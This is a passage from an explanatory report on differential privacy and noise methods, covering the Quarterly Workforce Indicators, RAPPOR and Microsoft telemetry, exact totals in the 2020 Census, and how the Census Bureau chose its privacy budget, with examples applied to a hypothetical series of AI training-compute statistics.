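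The Bureau draws a random factor for each employer and another for each of its workplaces, and multiplies the workplace's true figures by the factor before adding them into any table. The factor always differs from 1 by at least c percent and at most d percent. With a = 1 + c/100 and b = 1 + d/100, the probability density of a factor δ (here a multiplier, not the failure probability) is

(b − δ) / (b − a)² for δ between a and b,

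with a mirror image below 1. Small distortions are likelier than large ones, but no employer's figures go into a table unaltered. The Bureau keeps c and d secret. All workplaces of one employer have factors on the same side of 1, so an employer's distortions cannot cancel out across its own branches.

Suppose the Bureau randomly draws a factor of 1.08 for a workplace with 200 employees. It counts the workplace as having 216 employees in its tables, or 270 if the workplace grows to 250. The Bureau keeps the same factor for every later quarter and every revision, so a corrected figure does not give outsiders a second independent estimate from the same data.

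The Bureau uses three other protections alongside the factor. Each quarter it applies a statewide weight that makes total private employment match another official count. It withholds employment counts based on only one or two people or employers, and it flags figures that the noise has distorted heavily. It never withholds total payroll, because the distortion is supposed to be enough to protect a dollar amount.

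The Bureau has to withhold small counts because rounding to whole people often erases a distortion of a few percent. In a test on Illinois data, Abowd and colleagues found that the noise left 96% of counts of one and 77% of counts of three unchanged. In the most detailed tables they examined for Illinois and Maryland, the Bureau suppressed about a quarter of the employment figures. In tables with broad industry groups, the share was 5% to 10%.

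The same problem would make percentage noise a poor choice for the active-company count. Suppose each active company counted as either 0.9 or 1.1, with equal probability. If the true count were 12, the noisy total would round to 12 in 85% of draws. If the chip supplier knew that 11 other companies had trained, a published 12 would raise its estimate of the probability that the fortieth had trained from 50% to 88%. The method suits quantities such as payroll or total operations better than a count to which each company contributes 0 or 1.

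### How accurate the Quarterly Workforce Indicators are

The permanent factors preserve trends well. Abowd and colleagues measured the correlation between each quarter's figure and the previous one, with and without the protections, for broad industry groups in Illinois and Maryland counties. The median difference was about 0.001 or less.

McKinney and colleagues later measured the total error in five of the indicators, using data for 11 states and Washington, D.C., from 1995 to 2016. They judged the figures very accurate for groups of at least 10 jobs and usable with caution for three to nine. In tables of total employment by industry and county, the results were:

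| Jobs in the group | Typical error relative to the count | Share of error variance from added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 15% | 56% |
| 10–99 | 9.4% | 71% |
| 100–999 | 5.9% | 80% |
| 1,000 or more | 3.4% | 94% |

Noise is thus the main source of error in the large groups, though that error is small. In finer tables that also split workers by race and ethnicity, most of the error in small groups came from estimating missing worker characteristics, so removing the noise would have improved those figures much less.

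Both evaluations include authors from the team that designed the system. Webb and colleagues cite a less favorable study of the older single-period method that the Bureau had extended for these indicators. It found too little protection for small groups and significant distortion in large totals. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that the system is "not formally private". It meets some necessary conditions for preventing outsiders from reconstructing the underlying records, but no ε limits what a long series reveals.

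### Stored answers in software telemetry

Software companies tried a similar idea in the 2010s to get regular statistics from users' devices without collecting true answers. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) described a system that Google had begun to use in its Chrome browser. The system builds on a survey technique from the 1960s in which people flip coins to decide whether to answer truthfully. In the two-coin version, a respondent gives the true yes-or-no answer 75% of the time, which corresponds to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

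Flipping new coins every day would expose the respondent to the averaging attack. If 75 of 100 answers are "yes", the chance that the truth is "no" is about 10^−24. RAPPOR therefore makes the browser randomize its answer once, store the result and use it in all later reports on the same value. This is called memoization. An attacker who sees any number of reports learns only the stored answer, which may be false.

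A browser that always sent the same stored answer could become easy to track, so RAPPOR adds fresh noise to each report. Over time an attacker can average away this fresh noise, but not the noise already in the stored answer.

Memoization is fully effective only if the true value stays the same or its changes are unrelated to each other. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of asking users their age in days every day. Each day's value is new, so it gets a new stored answer, and together the answers eventually reveal the person's age.

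Microsoft faced this problem with app usage measured in seconds, which changes slightly almost every day. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin solved part of it in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017) by randomly rounding each value to one of a few widely spaced levels before looking up the stored answer. The rounding hides most small changes without biasing the average. Fresh noise added at the end helps hide when a large change happened. Microsoft deployed the system on millions of devices, starting with a 2017 update to Windows 10.

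Ding and colleagues state that memoization by itself violates differential privacy, however small ε is for each stored answer, because the collector can distinguish a user whose answers change from one whose answers never do. They consider the leak limited because a changed answer reveals neither the old value nor the new one. This reasoning is weaker for the active-company count, where each company has only two possible values. An outsider who knows that a company trained last quarter and sees its status change can conclude that it has stopped.

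### When the change is exact

In the first quarter, the office added noise of −1.7 to a true count of 12 and got 10.3. If it reuses that noise value in the second quarter and the count rises to 13, the figure becomes 11.3. The change is exactly 1, and rounding the figures to 10 and 11 does not hide it. If the supplier knows that none of the other 39 companies started or stopped, it can conclude that the fortieth started.

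No finite ε covers reusing the same noise in both quarters. The two published figures could then differ by 1 only if the true count changed, so the ratio between the probabilities of that result with and without a change is infinite. If outsiders learn the true count for a single quarter, perhaps because a long power shortage stopped all training, they can subtract it from the published figure to find the noise, and then work out every other count in the series, past and future, exactly.

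A permanent percentage factor leaks growth rates in the same way. When the workplace with 200 employees grew to 250, its distorted figure rose from 216 to 270, which is also growth of 25%. If that workplace is the only one in its industry and county, an unsuppressed table would reveal its exact growth rate.

In the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, suppression hides employment counts for such a workplace, and the changing statewide weight shifts published growth slightly. But payroll is always published, so outsiders could still estimate a sole employer's payroll growth closely. The design allows this because Abowd and colleagues wanted to preserve trends. For quantities such as payroll, their standard requires uncertainty about the amount but not separately about its growth. The system calculates net job growth by multiplying the true growth rate by distorted employment.

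Such a leak could matter more in AI. Suppose the office published total training operations by chip type, and only one company used a certain chip. If the company's total rose from 2 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 and the office multiplied both figures by 1.08, it would publish 2.16 × 10^26 and 6.48 × 10^26. Competitors would not know the exact amounts, but they could tell that the company had tripled its training compute. If the company disclosed its total for one quarter, they could calculate the factor and recover its totals for all the other quarters.

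### Choosing between fresh and reused noise

For the active-company count, the two approaches have opposite weaknesses:

| | Fresh noise each quarter | Same noise every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one count | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| After averaging 20 quarters with an unchanged count | 0.63 | 2.83 |
| Standard deviation of a change between quarters | 4.0 | 0 |
| Limit on one company's total loss | 10 | none |

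Fresh noise is the better choice for a series meant to show change. The office can limit what outsiders learn from averaging versions by publishing fewer of them and counting each one against the privacy budget. Reused noise reveals exact changes, and the office has no comparable remedy for that. Rounding to the nearest five would hide many of these changes, but an outsider would still learn something whenever a figure crossed a rounding boundary.

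Drawing new noise only when a company corrects its filing does not work either, because readers would see which figures had changed and infer that a company had misfiled. The office has to decide when to draw new noise by a rule that doesn't depend on the filings, or else use part of the privacy budget on a noisy test like the ones used for sliding windows.

Two versions of a count can also share part of their noise. Suppose the final version has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.83, and the preliminary one has the same noise plus an independent draw of the same size. For a company whose filing did not change, the pair reveals no more than the final version alone, with ρ = 0.0625. Independent noise with the same standard deviations would give 0.094. But for a company whose filing changed, only the extra draw hides the correction, and ρ can reach 0.31. Sharing noise therefore uses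 less of the budget for companies that file correctly the first time, but can use more for those that don't. A guarantee that covers every company has to use 0.31.

A simpler plan is to set aside part of the budget for corrections before the series starts. These are the choices for a total ε of 10 per company over five years, with Laplace noise:

| Plan | Releases | ε for each | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
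| One version of each count | 20 | 0.5 | ±6 |
| One version, plus one correction a year | 25 | 0.4 | ±7.5 |
| Two versions of each count | 40 | 0.25 | ±12 |
| Three versions of each count | 60 | 0.17 | ±18 |

Reserving a fifth of the budget for one correction a year widens the margin only from ±6 to ±7.5. The office could use the reserve to recompute each fourth-quarter count on a fixed date, whether or not any company had amended its filing. It could also hold the reserve for events that are already public, such as a new legal threshold or a company's announcement that its filing was wrong. Errors that only officials know about would have to wait for the fixed date.

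## Which totals are published exactly

An office may have reasons to publish some totals without noise. A reserve for corrections does not help with these totals, and a privacy budget cannot account for them in the usual way. The US Census Bureau faced this problem in the 2020 Census, when it published a short list of exact totals alongside noisy tables.

### The exact totals in the 2020 Census

The Bureau calls an exact total an invariant. Its Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee (DSEP), which also set the 2020 privacy budget, chose a list in September 2019 for a trial of the new methods on data from the 2010 Census. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) names three kinds of exact figure:

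- the total population of each state
- the number of housing units in each census block
- the number of group quarters in each block, by type

A block is the smallest census area, with an average of 29 people in 2010. Group quarters are places such as prisons, nursing homes and student dormitories. The committee had noise added to the counts of voting-age people and occupied housing units at every geographic level, including states.

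The list hardly changed for the 2020 Census itself. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) gives the final version: the population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block. The number of people living in those homes and group quarters is noisy, so a reader can be sure that a block contains a prison but not how many prisoners it holds.

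State populations are exact because the Constitution requires the government to divide seats in the House of Representatives according to an "actual Enumeration". Abowd and colleagues point out that only the allocation of seats has to be exact, but the committee decided that exact state populations were the most transparent and practical way to ensure that.

The Bureau published the other two totals exactly for operational reasons. It gives local governments the number of addresses in each block so that they can look for missing ones, and local experts use public information about prisons and dormitories to keep the address list up to date. The Bureau therefore treated these counts as already public.

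The 2010 Census had many more exact totals. The Bureau protected it mainly by swapping the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. Swapped households had to have the same number of people and the same number of adults, so every block's total population and voting-age population stayed exact, as Abowd and Hawes (2023) explain in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*.

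Swapping also leaves totals for larger areas unchanged. If households trade places only within a county, every count of people's characteristics for the whole county is exact. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025) gives the number of Americans aged 25 to 34 as an example of a figure that is exact under any form of swapping but was noisy in the 2020 census.

Publishing so many exact figures makes it easier to work out the records behind them. When the Bureau tried to rebuild individual records from a small part of the published 2010 tables, 91.8% of the rebuilt records matched the confidential ones on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The low rate of swapping also contributed. The Bureau considered keeping block populations exact again in 2020 but decided against it.

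### Why an exact total has no finite ε

Suppose the office publishes the exact active-company count for the first quarter, which is 12. Let D be the true data, in which the fortieth company trained, and let D′ be the same data except that it did not. Then

Pr[M(D) = 12] = 1 and Pr[M(D′) = 12] = 0.

Differential privacy would require 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which no finite ε satisfies for any δ below 1. Gao, Gong and Yu (2021) use the same argument in *Subspace Differential Privacy* to show that no procedure can keep such a total exact and still meet the ordinary definition. Abowd and colleagues equate an exact total with infinite privacy loss and leave exact totals out of their privacy accounting for the 2020 Census.

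An exact total can have an infinite privacy loss and still reveal almost nothing. The exact population of a large state reveals almost nothing about one resident, because nobody knows about all the others. An exact count of 12 active companies among 40 leaves about 5.6 billion possible combinations for someone who knows nothing else, but a chip supplier who knows whether each of the other 39 was active can work out whether the last one was. Since ε is infinite in both cases, the office can't use it to tell a harmless exact total from a harmful one.

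The original definition of differential privacy compared only datasets with the same number of records, so a publisher could always release that number exactly, as Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026) note in *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics*. The number of companies in the invented compute series can also be published exactly, because the series' guarantee covers what each company did, not whether it is on the public list.

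### Protection among datasets that agree

Researchers have extended this idea to other exact totals by comparing only datasets that have the same values for them. Gong and Meng (2020), in *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure*, liken this to conditioning in statistics, since the guarantee limits how much more the noisy figures can reveal once the exact totals are known.

Exact totals use none of the privacy budget under the restated guarantee. Bailie and colleagues prove that an exact total has zero privacy loss when the datasets being compared all agree on it, and infinite loss if any two of them disagree on it and are a finite number of changes apart. They also prove that the 2020 Census system meets its stated budget under the restated guarantee. No finite budget is large enough if the datasets are not required to agree on all three kinds of exact total.

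The restatement also changes how far apart the closest datasets are. *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics* (Cho and Awan, 2024) gives an example with three people whose true values are 0, 1 and 1. If the publisher releases the exact sum of 2, only three datasets remain possible, and any two of them differ in two people's values. Noise designed to hide a change in one person's data now has to hide changes in two, which doubles the bound on the privacy loss. If the exact sum were 0, only one dataset would be possible, so releasing the sum would reveal everyone's value.

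The same happens with the active-company count. If the office publishes it exactly as 12, the fortieth company can change from active to inactive only if another company changes from inactive to active. Suppose the office also publishes a noisy table of active companies by chip type, with ε = 0.5 for one company. Because two companies must change together, the privacy loss can reach 1. Cho and Awan would report ε = 1 for this table, while Bailie and colleagues would report 0.5 for each company that changes. Both figures describe the same noise and protection, so the office has to state which convention it uses.

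When the office publishes an exact count, the protection that remains depends on what an outsider already knows. Suppose an outsider knows what 38 of the 40 companies did. If the count implies that one of the other two trained, noise in the table still keeps the outsider's confidence about which one it was to at most 73%, up from 50%. If both or neither trained, the count reveals this with certainty. Without an exact count, the ordinary guarantee holds however much an outsider knows.

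Gao and colleagues restated the guarantee as subspace differential privacy, which applies the usual limit on privacy loss only to the parts of the output that the exact totals do not determine. If the sum of two counts is published exactly, for example, it protects the difference between them. Cho and Awan object that it still compares datasets that differ in one person, and these usually have different exact totals. Anyone who sees the totals can tell such datasets apart, so the stated ε does not measure what an outsider can learn. *Integer Subspace Differential Privacy* (2022) avoids the problem by limiting privacy loss only between datasets with the same exact counts.

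An office can lower the ε of any conditional guarantee by publishing more exact totals. If it declared every figure exact, it could publish all its data and truthfully report ε = 0. Bailie and colleagues calculated ε for two ways the Census Bureau could have swapped households in the 2020 Census. Swapping half of all households between counties in the same state would have given an ε of 16.4. Swapping only 5%, between households of the same size within a small group of blocks, would have given an ε of 11.4. The second plan has the smaller ε, although it alters far fewer records and leaves many more local totals exact.

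### Making noisy detail add up

Readers expect the parts of a table to add up to its total. If the total is exact and the parts are noisy, the publisher almost always has to adjust the parts to make them add up.

The TopDown Algorithm, the Census Bureau's system for the main 2020 tables, first adds Gaussian noise to counts at every level, from the nation down to the block. It then works down the same levels and searches for a set of records that fits the noisy counts as closely as possible, matches the exact totals, and produces no negative or fractional counts.

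The compute office could do this on a small scale. Suppose it publishes the exact count of 12 and divides it between two types of chip, A and B, counting each company under the type it uses most. A company that switches types changes both counts by 1, so the sensitivity is 2, and ε = 0.5 requires Laplace noise with scale 4. In truth all 12 companies use type A. Here are two possible draws:

| Noise | Noisy counts | Closest pair adding up to 12 | Published |
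|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4 and 2.0 | 10.6 and 2.0 | 10.3 and 1.7 | 10 and 2 |
| −0.5 and −3.5 | 11.5 and −3.5 | 13.5 and −1.5 | 12 and 0 |

In the second row, the office cannot publish a negative count, so it raises type B to 0 and lowers type A to 12. This removes errors that would push type B below zero but keeps errors that push it up, so the published counts average about 10.5 and 1.5 before rounding, instead of 12 and 0. If the two counts did not have to add up to 12, type B would still be too high on average, but type A would be right on average. Because the total is exact, type A is too low by the same amount that type B is too high.

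Gao and colleagues found signs of this bias in test data that the Bureau released in November 2020. For each of 48 states and territories, they compared the error in each county's population with the county's size. In 37 of them the error tended to fall as population rose, and in 11 of those the trend was statistically significant. This means small counties tended to gain people and large ones to lose them. Abowd and colleagues state that the noisy counts are unbiased and that the adjustment causes the bias. They say the hardest part of building the system is controlling this bias and errors that depend on the data.

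The Bureau later also released the noisy counts, and the compute office could do the same without using more of its privacy budget. It could also choose noise that doesn't change the exact total. Gao and colleagues remove the part of the noise that would change the total, then add the rest to the counts. The errors then average zero, but only if the office is willing to publish a negative number when the true count is 0.

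Gong and Meng instead draw the noise only from combinations that leave the total unchanged. For two counts, they draw one Laplace value, add it to one count and subtract it from the other. At ε = 0.5 the noise has a standard deviation of 2.83, compared with 4 for the closest-pair method before the ban on negative figures, and the privacy guarantee is the same. The method becomes slow for large tables. In a test with 46 counts and several exact totals, the algorithm accepted only 1.68% of its draws.

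Gong and Meng also warn against assuming that the adjustment leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged. Unlike rounding a noisy count, matching a noisy table to an exact total uses the filings again, because the total is calculated from them. The office therefore has to work out a new guarantee for the adjusted table instead of reusing the one for the noisy counts.

### Candidates in a compute series

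In the invented series, the number of companies that have to report can be published exactly without harm, because anyone can count the names on the public list. An exact count would have been riskier under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal, because companies that only planned to cross a threshold would also have had to report. If the number had risen from 8 to 9 just after one company bought land for a data center, readers could have guessed that company's plans.

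A second candidate is the national total of training operations. If many companies of similar size contributed to it, an outsider would need good information about nearly all of them to work out any one company's figure. But the AI industry may not be that evenly divided. Suppose the largest company accounts for 60% of the total and the second largest for 25%. The second can subtract its own figure and conclude that the largest used at most 75% of the total, a quarter more than it actually used.

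The third candidate is any figure that companies have disclosed themselves, since noise can no longer protect it. The office should copy the figure from the announcement, not the filing. If a company has announced "about 5 × 10^26 operations" and the office prints 5.8 × 10^26, readers learn something the company chose not to say. Even an official statement that the two figures agree reveals something about the filing.

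Public announcements also make other exact totals more dangerous, because outsiders can subtract them.

### Three companies and one total

Suppose that only three of the 40 companies, A, B and C, carry out training runs above 10^27 operations, and that the office publishes an exact quarterly total of operations for this group. Company B discloses its own figure every quarter to impress investors. Company A knows its own figure, so it can calculate C's. All figures are in units of 10^27 operations:

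| Quarter | Exact total | A's own figure | B's public figure | C's figure, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Company A learns that Company C tripled its training compute in the third quarter, even though C has disclosed nothing and nobody has leaked a filing. C can calculate A's figures in the same way, while B can work out only A and C's combined total. If B rounded its figures to the nearest 0.5, A's estimate of C would be off by at most 0.25, and the tripling would still be obvious.

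Suppose the office also publishes its noisy active-company count with ε = 0.5 each quarter and records every noisy release in a ledger. After four quarters, the ledger shows a total of 2 for each company. An official who relied on it would conclude that an outsider who started out 50% sure of any fact about company C could become at most 88% sure of it. But A knows C's compute exactly. The ledger doesn't reflect this because it leaves out the exact total, which has no finite ε under the ordinary definition and an ε of zero under the conditional one.

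The office could list its exact totals next to the ε values, with the number of companies behind each total. Before publication, it could also check whether any contributor could find another's figure by subtraction. That check can cover only what is public at the time. If B kept its figures secret for two years and then published them all, A could work out C's figures for all eight quarters. Abowd and colleagues raise the same problem with withholding selected figures, which can fail to protect data if missing information becomes public later.

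Several exact totals can also reveal more together than separately. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to linking two databases. If the office published exact totals by chip type and by country, a company might be able to work out a rival's figure by subtraction, even if neither set was enough by itself.

The noise needed to protect each company would make the three-company total too inaccurate to be useful. If the office assumed that no company could exceed 6 × 10^27 operations in a quarter, ε = 0.5 would require Laplace noise with a scale of 12 × 10^27, as large as the whole fourth-quarter total. For a group this small, the office has to withhold the total or publish something much less precise.

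### Exact totals or none

The best argument for publishing exact figures is that laws may depend on them. For example, a law might require new safety measures once 15 companies are training above the threshold. If the true count is 14, a noisy count with ε = 0.5 has a 39% chance of coming out at 15 or more, and a company would have good reason to challenge measures based on that count.

But a legal use does not always require publication, because officials can apply the law to the true count. If the public needs to know the outcome, the office can announce only whether the count has reached 15. The announcement would be exact, so it would have no finite ε either, but one company could change it only when the true count was 14 or 15. The Census committee could likewise have kept only the allocation of House seats exact.

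Public trust is another argument for publishing the number of active companies exactly. If 12 companies have announced training runs and the office reports 10 active companies, readers will think the office is incompetent. When the true count is 12, the noisy count falls below it 39% of the time. The office can avoid an obviously false figure by never publishing a count lower than the number of companies that public sources show to be active. This uses no privacy budget, though it makes the published count somewhat too high on average.

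Consistency with other sources is another reason to publish a total exactly. The Census Bureau had already released the number of housing units per block, so a different number in the census tables would have confused readers while hiding little. Similarly, if another agency publishes an exact compute total, the office gains little by adding noise to its own version. But the office should not publish an exact total first because it expects another agency to do so.

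The argument for publishing no exact totals is that the office then does not have to guess what competitors, suppliers or former employees know now or may learn later. If it publishes even one exact total drawn from the filings, it has to guess again. A census office can safely assume that nobody in a state of several million people knows everyone else's answers. The same assumption is unsafe for 40 companies that watch each other closely, and plainly wrong for three.

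The office should publish a figure exactly only if it could have compiled that figure without the filings. This rule would allow exact figures for the number of companies on the public list and for whatever companies have announced. Banning all exact figures would be too strict, because the office would have to add noise even to the length of that list. The rule would exclude the exact number of active companies and the exact total of operations, which are probably the two figures readers most want.

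## How the Census Bureau set its 2020 privacy budget

The committee that chose which 2020 Census totals to publish exactly also decided how much noise to add to everything else. In 2019 it allowed a total ε of 6 for a set of trial tables. In 2022 it allowed 53 for the second large set of real tables. Mathematics didn't require either number, so it is useful to ask who chose them, on what evidence and under what pressure.

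### The committee and its advisers

DSEP has 15 members, according to the Census Bureau's *Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee* page. The deputy director chairs the committee and nominates two of its members. The others serve because of their jobs and include the heads of the census, survey, economic and field programs, the chief scientist and the chief privacy officer. The director, whom the president appoints, is not a member. While the committee was still weighing the final settings, *New DAS Phase*, a Census Bureau newsletter for data users, described it as made up solely of senior career executives.

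DSEP decided the total ε and how to divide it among tables and levels of geography. In its 2019 memorandum, the U.S. Census Bureau said it aimed for the lowest ε that would support users' legitimate needs. The committee had no formula for finding that value and relied on the staff who built the noise system and the staff demographers who would have to use the results.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later held a workshop where these staff repeated what they had shown DSEP in September 2019. According to *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* (2020), the staff had run the system on 2010 data for Virginia at nine values of ε, from 0.01 to 16. At 0.01, the system halved the populations of some counties and tripled those of others. The age chart for Winchester, a city of about 27,000, showed almost everyone as female and 46 years old. At ε = 1, county populations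 were within 10% of the truth, but even at 16 the Winchester chart had visible errors for single years of age.

The staff also repeated the attack that had persuaded the Bureau to give up swapping. In the original attack, they matched the rebuilt 2010 records to commercial data and correctly identified 17% of the population. With the new system at ε = 16, a very large value, the share fell to 8.2%. The share seemed to level off near 9% as ε grew and the noise vanished, so the noise at ε = 16 accounted for less than one percentage point of the drop. The rest must have come from other differences between the old tables and the new system's output.

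### From 6 to 19.61

DSEP chose ε = 6 for the October 2019 demonstration data, which applied the new method to the 2010 Census so that users could compare the results with the tables they already had. Of this, 4 went to data on people and 2 to data on housing. The system divided each part further. A census tract received 12% of the budget for people, and half of that went to the table used for redistricting, giving it an ε of 0.24 in each tract.

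The Bureau released three more rounds in 2020 and a fifth, with a much larger budget, in April 2021. The last row shows the final decision for the redistricting data, the block-level counts that states use to draw voting districts.

| Release | People | Housing | Sum of ε | Total ρ | ε from total ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 | 4 | 2 | 6 | not used | not used |
| September and November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.1885 | 4.0 |
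| April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 1.095 | 10.6 |
| Final, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 2.63 | 17.4 |

The Bureau's own accounts of the 2020 rounds conflict. Its April 2021 newsletter, *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets*, gives ε values of 4.0 for people and 0.5 for housing units in all four earlier releases. Abowd and colleagues give 4 and 2 for the first two releases and a total ρ of 0.1885 for the next two, when the Bureau switched from Laplace to Gaussian noise and to concentrated accounting. Converting the separate ρ values of 0.185 and 0.0035 at the Bureau's δ of 10^−10 gives ε values of 4.0 and 0.5, so the newsletter's figures are right only for the later pair. The housing share may have shrunk because the first files also included household tables that redistricting doesn't need.

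The Bureau deliberately kept the budget roughly constant through 2020, so any gain in accuracy between rounds had to come from a better algorithm. But users therefore spent more than a year judging data much noisier than the Bureau intended to publish, and many concluded that the method itself was unusable.

Once the algorithm had improved, the staff carried out more than 600 test runs to find a suitable budget. According to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, they wanted the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population in any area with at least 500 people to be within five percentage points of the census count at least 95% of the time. Courts need such shares to judge whether a district map violates the Voting Rights Act. The new districts did not exist yet, so the staff tested the target on counties, towns and groups of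 blocks instead.

The April 2021 data, with a budget of 12.2, met that target in full. DSEP nevertheless raised the budget to 19.61 on June 8. In the announcement, the Census Bureau (2021) credited feedback from users, who had found several problems:

- Counts for tribal areas had become less accurate than in the previous round.
- Errors in population counts differed between large and small places, and between diverse and uniform ones.
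- Towns, tracts, race and ethnicity, and the share of occupied homes all needed more accuracy.

Some remedies used no privacy budget. The staff rearranged the geographic levels so that tribal areas and towns were closer to the levels that receive noise directly, and adjusted the step that makes the tables add up. Most of the additional budget went to total population and to race by ethnicity for areas larger than a block. The committee refused one request for nearly perfect counts in every block because they would have left no effective privacy protection.

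The Bureau called an ε of 19.61 "exponentially higher" than 12.2, which is true of the worst case. The limit on how much more likely one record can make a result grew by a factor of e^7.41, or about 1,650. The noise changed much less. The total ρ rose by a factor of 2.4, which would cut the standard deviation of the noise by about 35% if the division among tables stayed the same. The committee's June decision could therefore look like an abandonment of protection or a modest adjustment, depending on whether a reader looks only at ε or only at the noise.

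The 19.61 is also larger than it needs to be. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) shows that 19.61 is the sum of two numbers, 17.14 and 2.47, that were each converted from ρ and rounded. Adding the ρ values first and converting once gives 17.44, which also appears in the Bureau's budget document.

### Later tables from the same census

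The redistricting data came out in August 2021. The next large release was the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File (DHC), with more than 7.5 billion figures on subjects such as age, family type and home ownership. It drew on the same census responses, so it further reduced the privacy protection of each response.

DSEP approved the DHC settings on October 20, 2022. In the announcement, the Census Bureau said that it had improved many tables but that parameters already set for the redistricting data limited gains in some others, such as the ages of people living in group quarters. Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues (2023) explain in *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* that the DHC figures have to add up to the published redistricting figures. This spared users two conflicting sets of numbers and let the new file reuse accurate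 older figures without further privacy loss. But wherever a redistricting figure contained a large error, the new tables had to contain it too, however large a privacy budget the committee approved.

The budget did not prevent the Bureau from allowing more privacy loss. According to the National Academies' *Impact of New Confidentiality-Protection Methods on 2020 Census Data Products* (2023), the combined ε for the redistricting and DHC files was 40 in a March 2022 demonstration and 53 in the final version. The 2019 memorandum had included a warning to users that many later publications would draw on "the global privacy-loss budget for the 2020 Census", but the National Academies panel found that the Bureau had never set a global budget.

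Three more products followed in 2023 and 2024. Detailed DHC-A counts people in hundreds of narrow ethnic groups and tribes, Detailed DHC-B covers their households, and a supplemental file links people with the homes they live in. The algorithm for Detailed DHC-A, described in *SafeTab-P* (2025), spends part of each group's budget on a noisy total, then uses that total to decide whether the group gets only a count or a table by sex and age. Because the decision is based on the noisy total, the budget already covers anything the decision reveals. *SafeTab-H* (2025) describes the algorithm for Detailed DHC-B, which has separate budgets for household type and for home ownership at each level of geography and ethnic detail.

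When DSEP set the budget for Detailed DHC-A, the staff put its ρ at 19.776. A year after the data were published, the Census Bureau's *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* (2024) announced that a better proof had halved that figure to 9.888, with no change to the data. The reduction was almost four times the entire redistricting budget of 2.63. The announcement explains that the total privacy loss from the census is the combined ρ of all the products, but it gives no total.

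If the ε of 53 came from a single conversion at the usual δ, it corresponds to a ρ of about 15. Adding Detailed DHC-A brings ρ to about 25 and ε to about 73. These are rough lower figures for the total because they leave out Detailed DHC-B and the supplemental file. Bailie and colleagues point out that the census guarantee covers only these main products, although the Bureau also uses the confidential data in later work such as its yearly population estimates. Swapping avoided this problem because the Bureau made all its 2010 tables from a single file that it had already altered.

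The committee was much stricter with figures on the quality of the census, such as the share of households in each tract that had answered for themselves. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, had recommended spending no budget on such figures below the state level. In slides for the National Academies panel, the Census Bureau said DSEP could approve some if users documented a need. The Bureau eventually published them with an ε of 3. They were so noisy that three percentages for each tract, which should have added up to roughly 100, often had a total far from it. The panel could not think of a plausible way to identify anyone from the exact figures, and the Bureau had not offered one. Sensitivity does not easily explain why these figures got an ε of 3 while the main tables, which had many more organized users, got 53.

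### Whether so high an ε protects anyone

The first critics worried that the Bureau would add too much noise. In 2019 Steven Ruggles, a historian who works with census data, and his colleagues were among those who called for formal tests before the Bureau committed itself. As ε rose, critics could also object that the Bureau was damaging its data without protecting anybody. Terada and colleagues cite Mueller and Santos-Lozada (2022) and Kenny and co-authors (2023), who questioned whether an ε of 19.61 was adequate. The National Academies panel also doubted that the final budgets gave much actual protection, and noted that experts had earlier considered such levels unsafe.

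Terada and colleagues reply that a large ε with a tiny δ is a poor summary of Gaussian noise. They consider an attacker who knows everything in the census except one person's record and must decide which of two possible records is true, wrongly rejecting the first in at most 1% of cases. The attacker would detect the second in 1% of cases with no data and in 100% with exact data. An ε of 19.61, taken literally, allows a detection rate of almost exactly 100%. The ρ of 2.63 from which that ε was derived allows at most 70%, and treating the noise as ordinary Gaussian noise gives about 49%.

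They calculate that an ε of 4.25, with δ at zero, would give the same limit of 70%. The equivalent ε is 2.94 if the attacker may be wrong in 5% of cases, and 3.18 if the attacker may be wrong in 10%. By this measure, the redistricting data had the protection of an ε of about 3 to 4, which is weak by the standards of the early literature but still meaningful.

The argument is convincing for the redistricting data but does not extend to the whole census. The redistricting and DHC files together have an estimated ρ of 15, and at that value the same Gaussian calculation gives the attacker a 99.9% success rate. This rate does not measure the risk to an ordinary resident, because no real attacker knows all but one of 330 million records. But the Bureau preferred the new method to swapping mainly because of its formal guarantee, and that guarantee was weak after the second release.

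A third group of critics complained that the Bureau had added more noise than its budget required. Su and colleagues found that 8.5% to 13.8% of the budget went unused at each geographic level taken separately, but the saving for all eight levels together is smaller. For the settings they studied, from an August 2022 demonstration, the Bureau's method gives a total ε of 21.97 and Su and colleagues' method gives 20.68, about 6% less. With their method, the Bureau could have kept the total at 21.97 and reduced noise variance by 8.6% everywhere. That improvement is worthwhile, but it is too small to settle the argument for either side and came too late to make the 2020 data more accurate.

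### The lawsuit and the National Academies review

Alabama sued the Commerce Department in March 2021, arguing that deliberately altered counts would deprive the state of the accurate data it needed to draw districts. The Bureau answered on April 13 with a declaration in which it also first announced the budget of 12.2. The Bureau compared the noise with the errors in any census, such as missed households and wrong answers. The noise changed an average county's population count by about 5 people, while ordinary errors in the 2010 Census left an uncertainty of about 960. For a block, the figures were 3 and 6.

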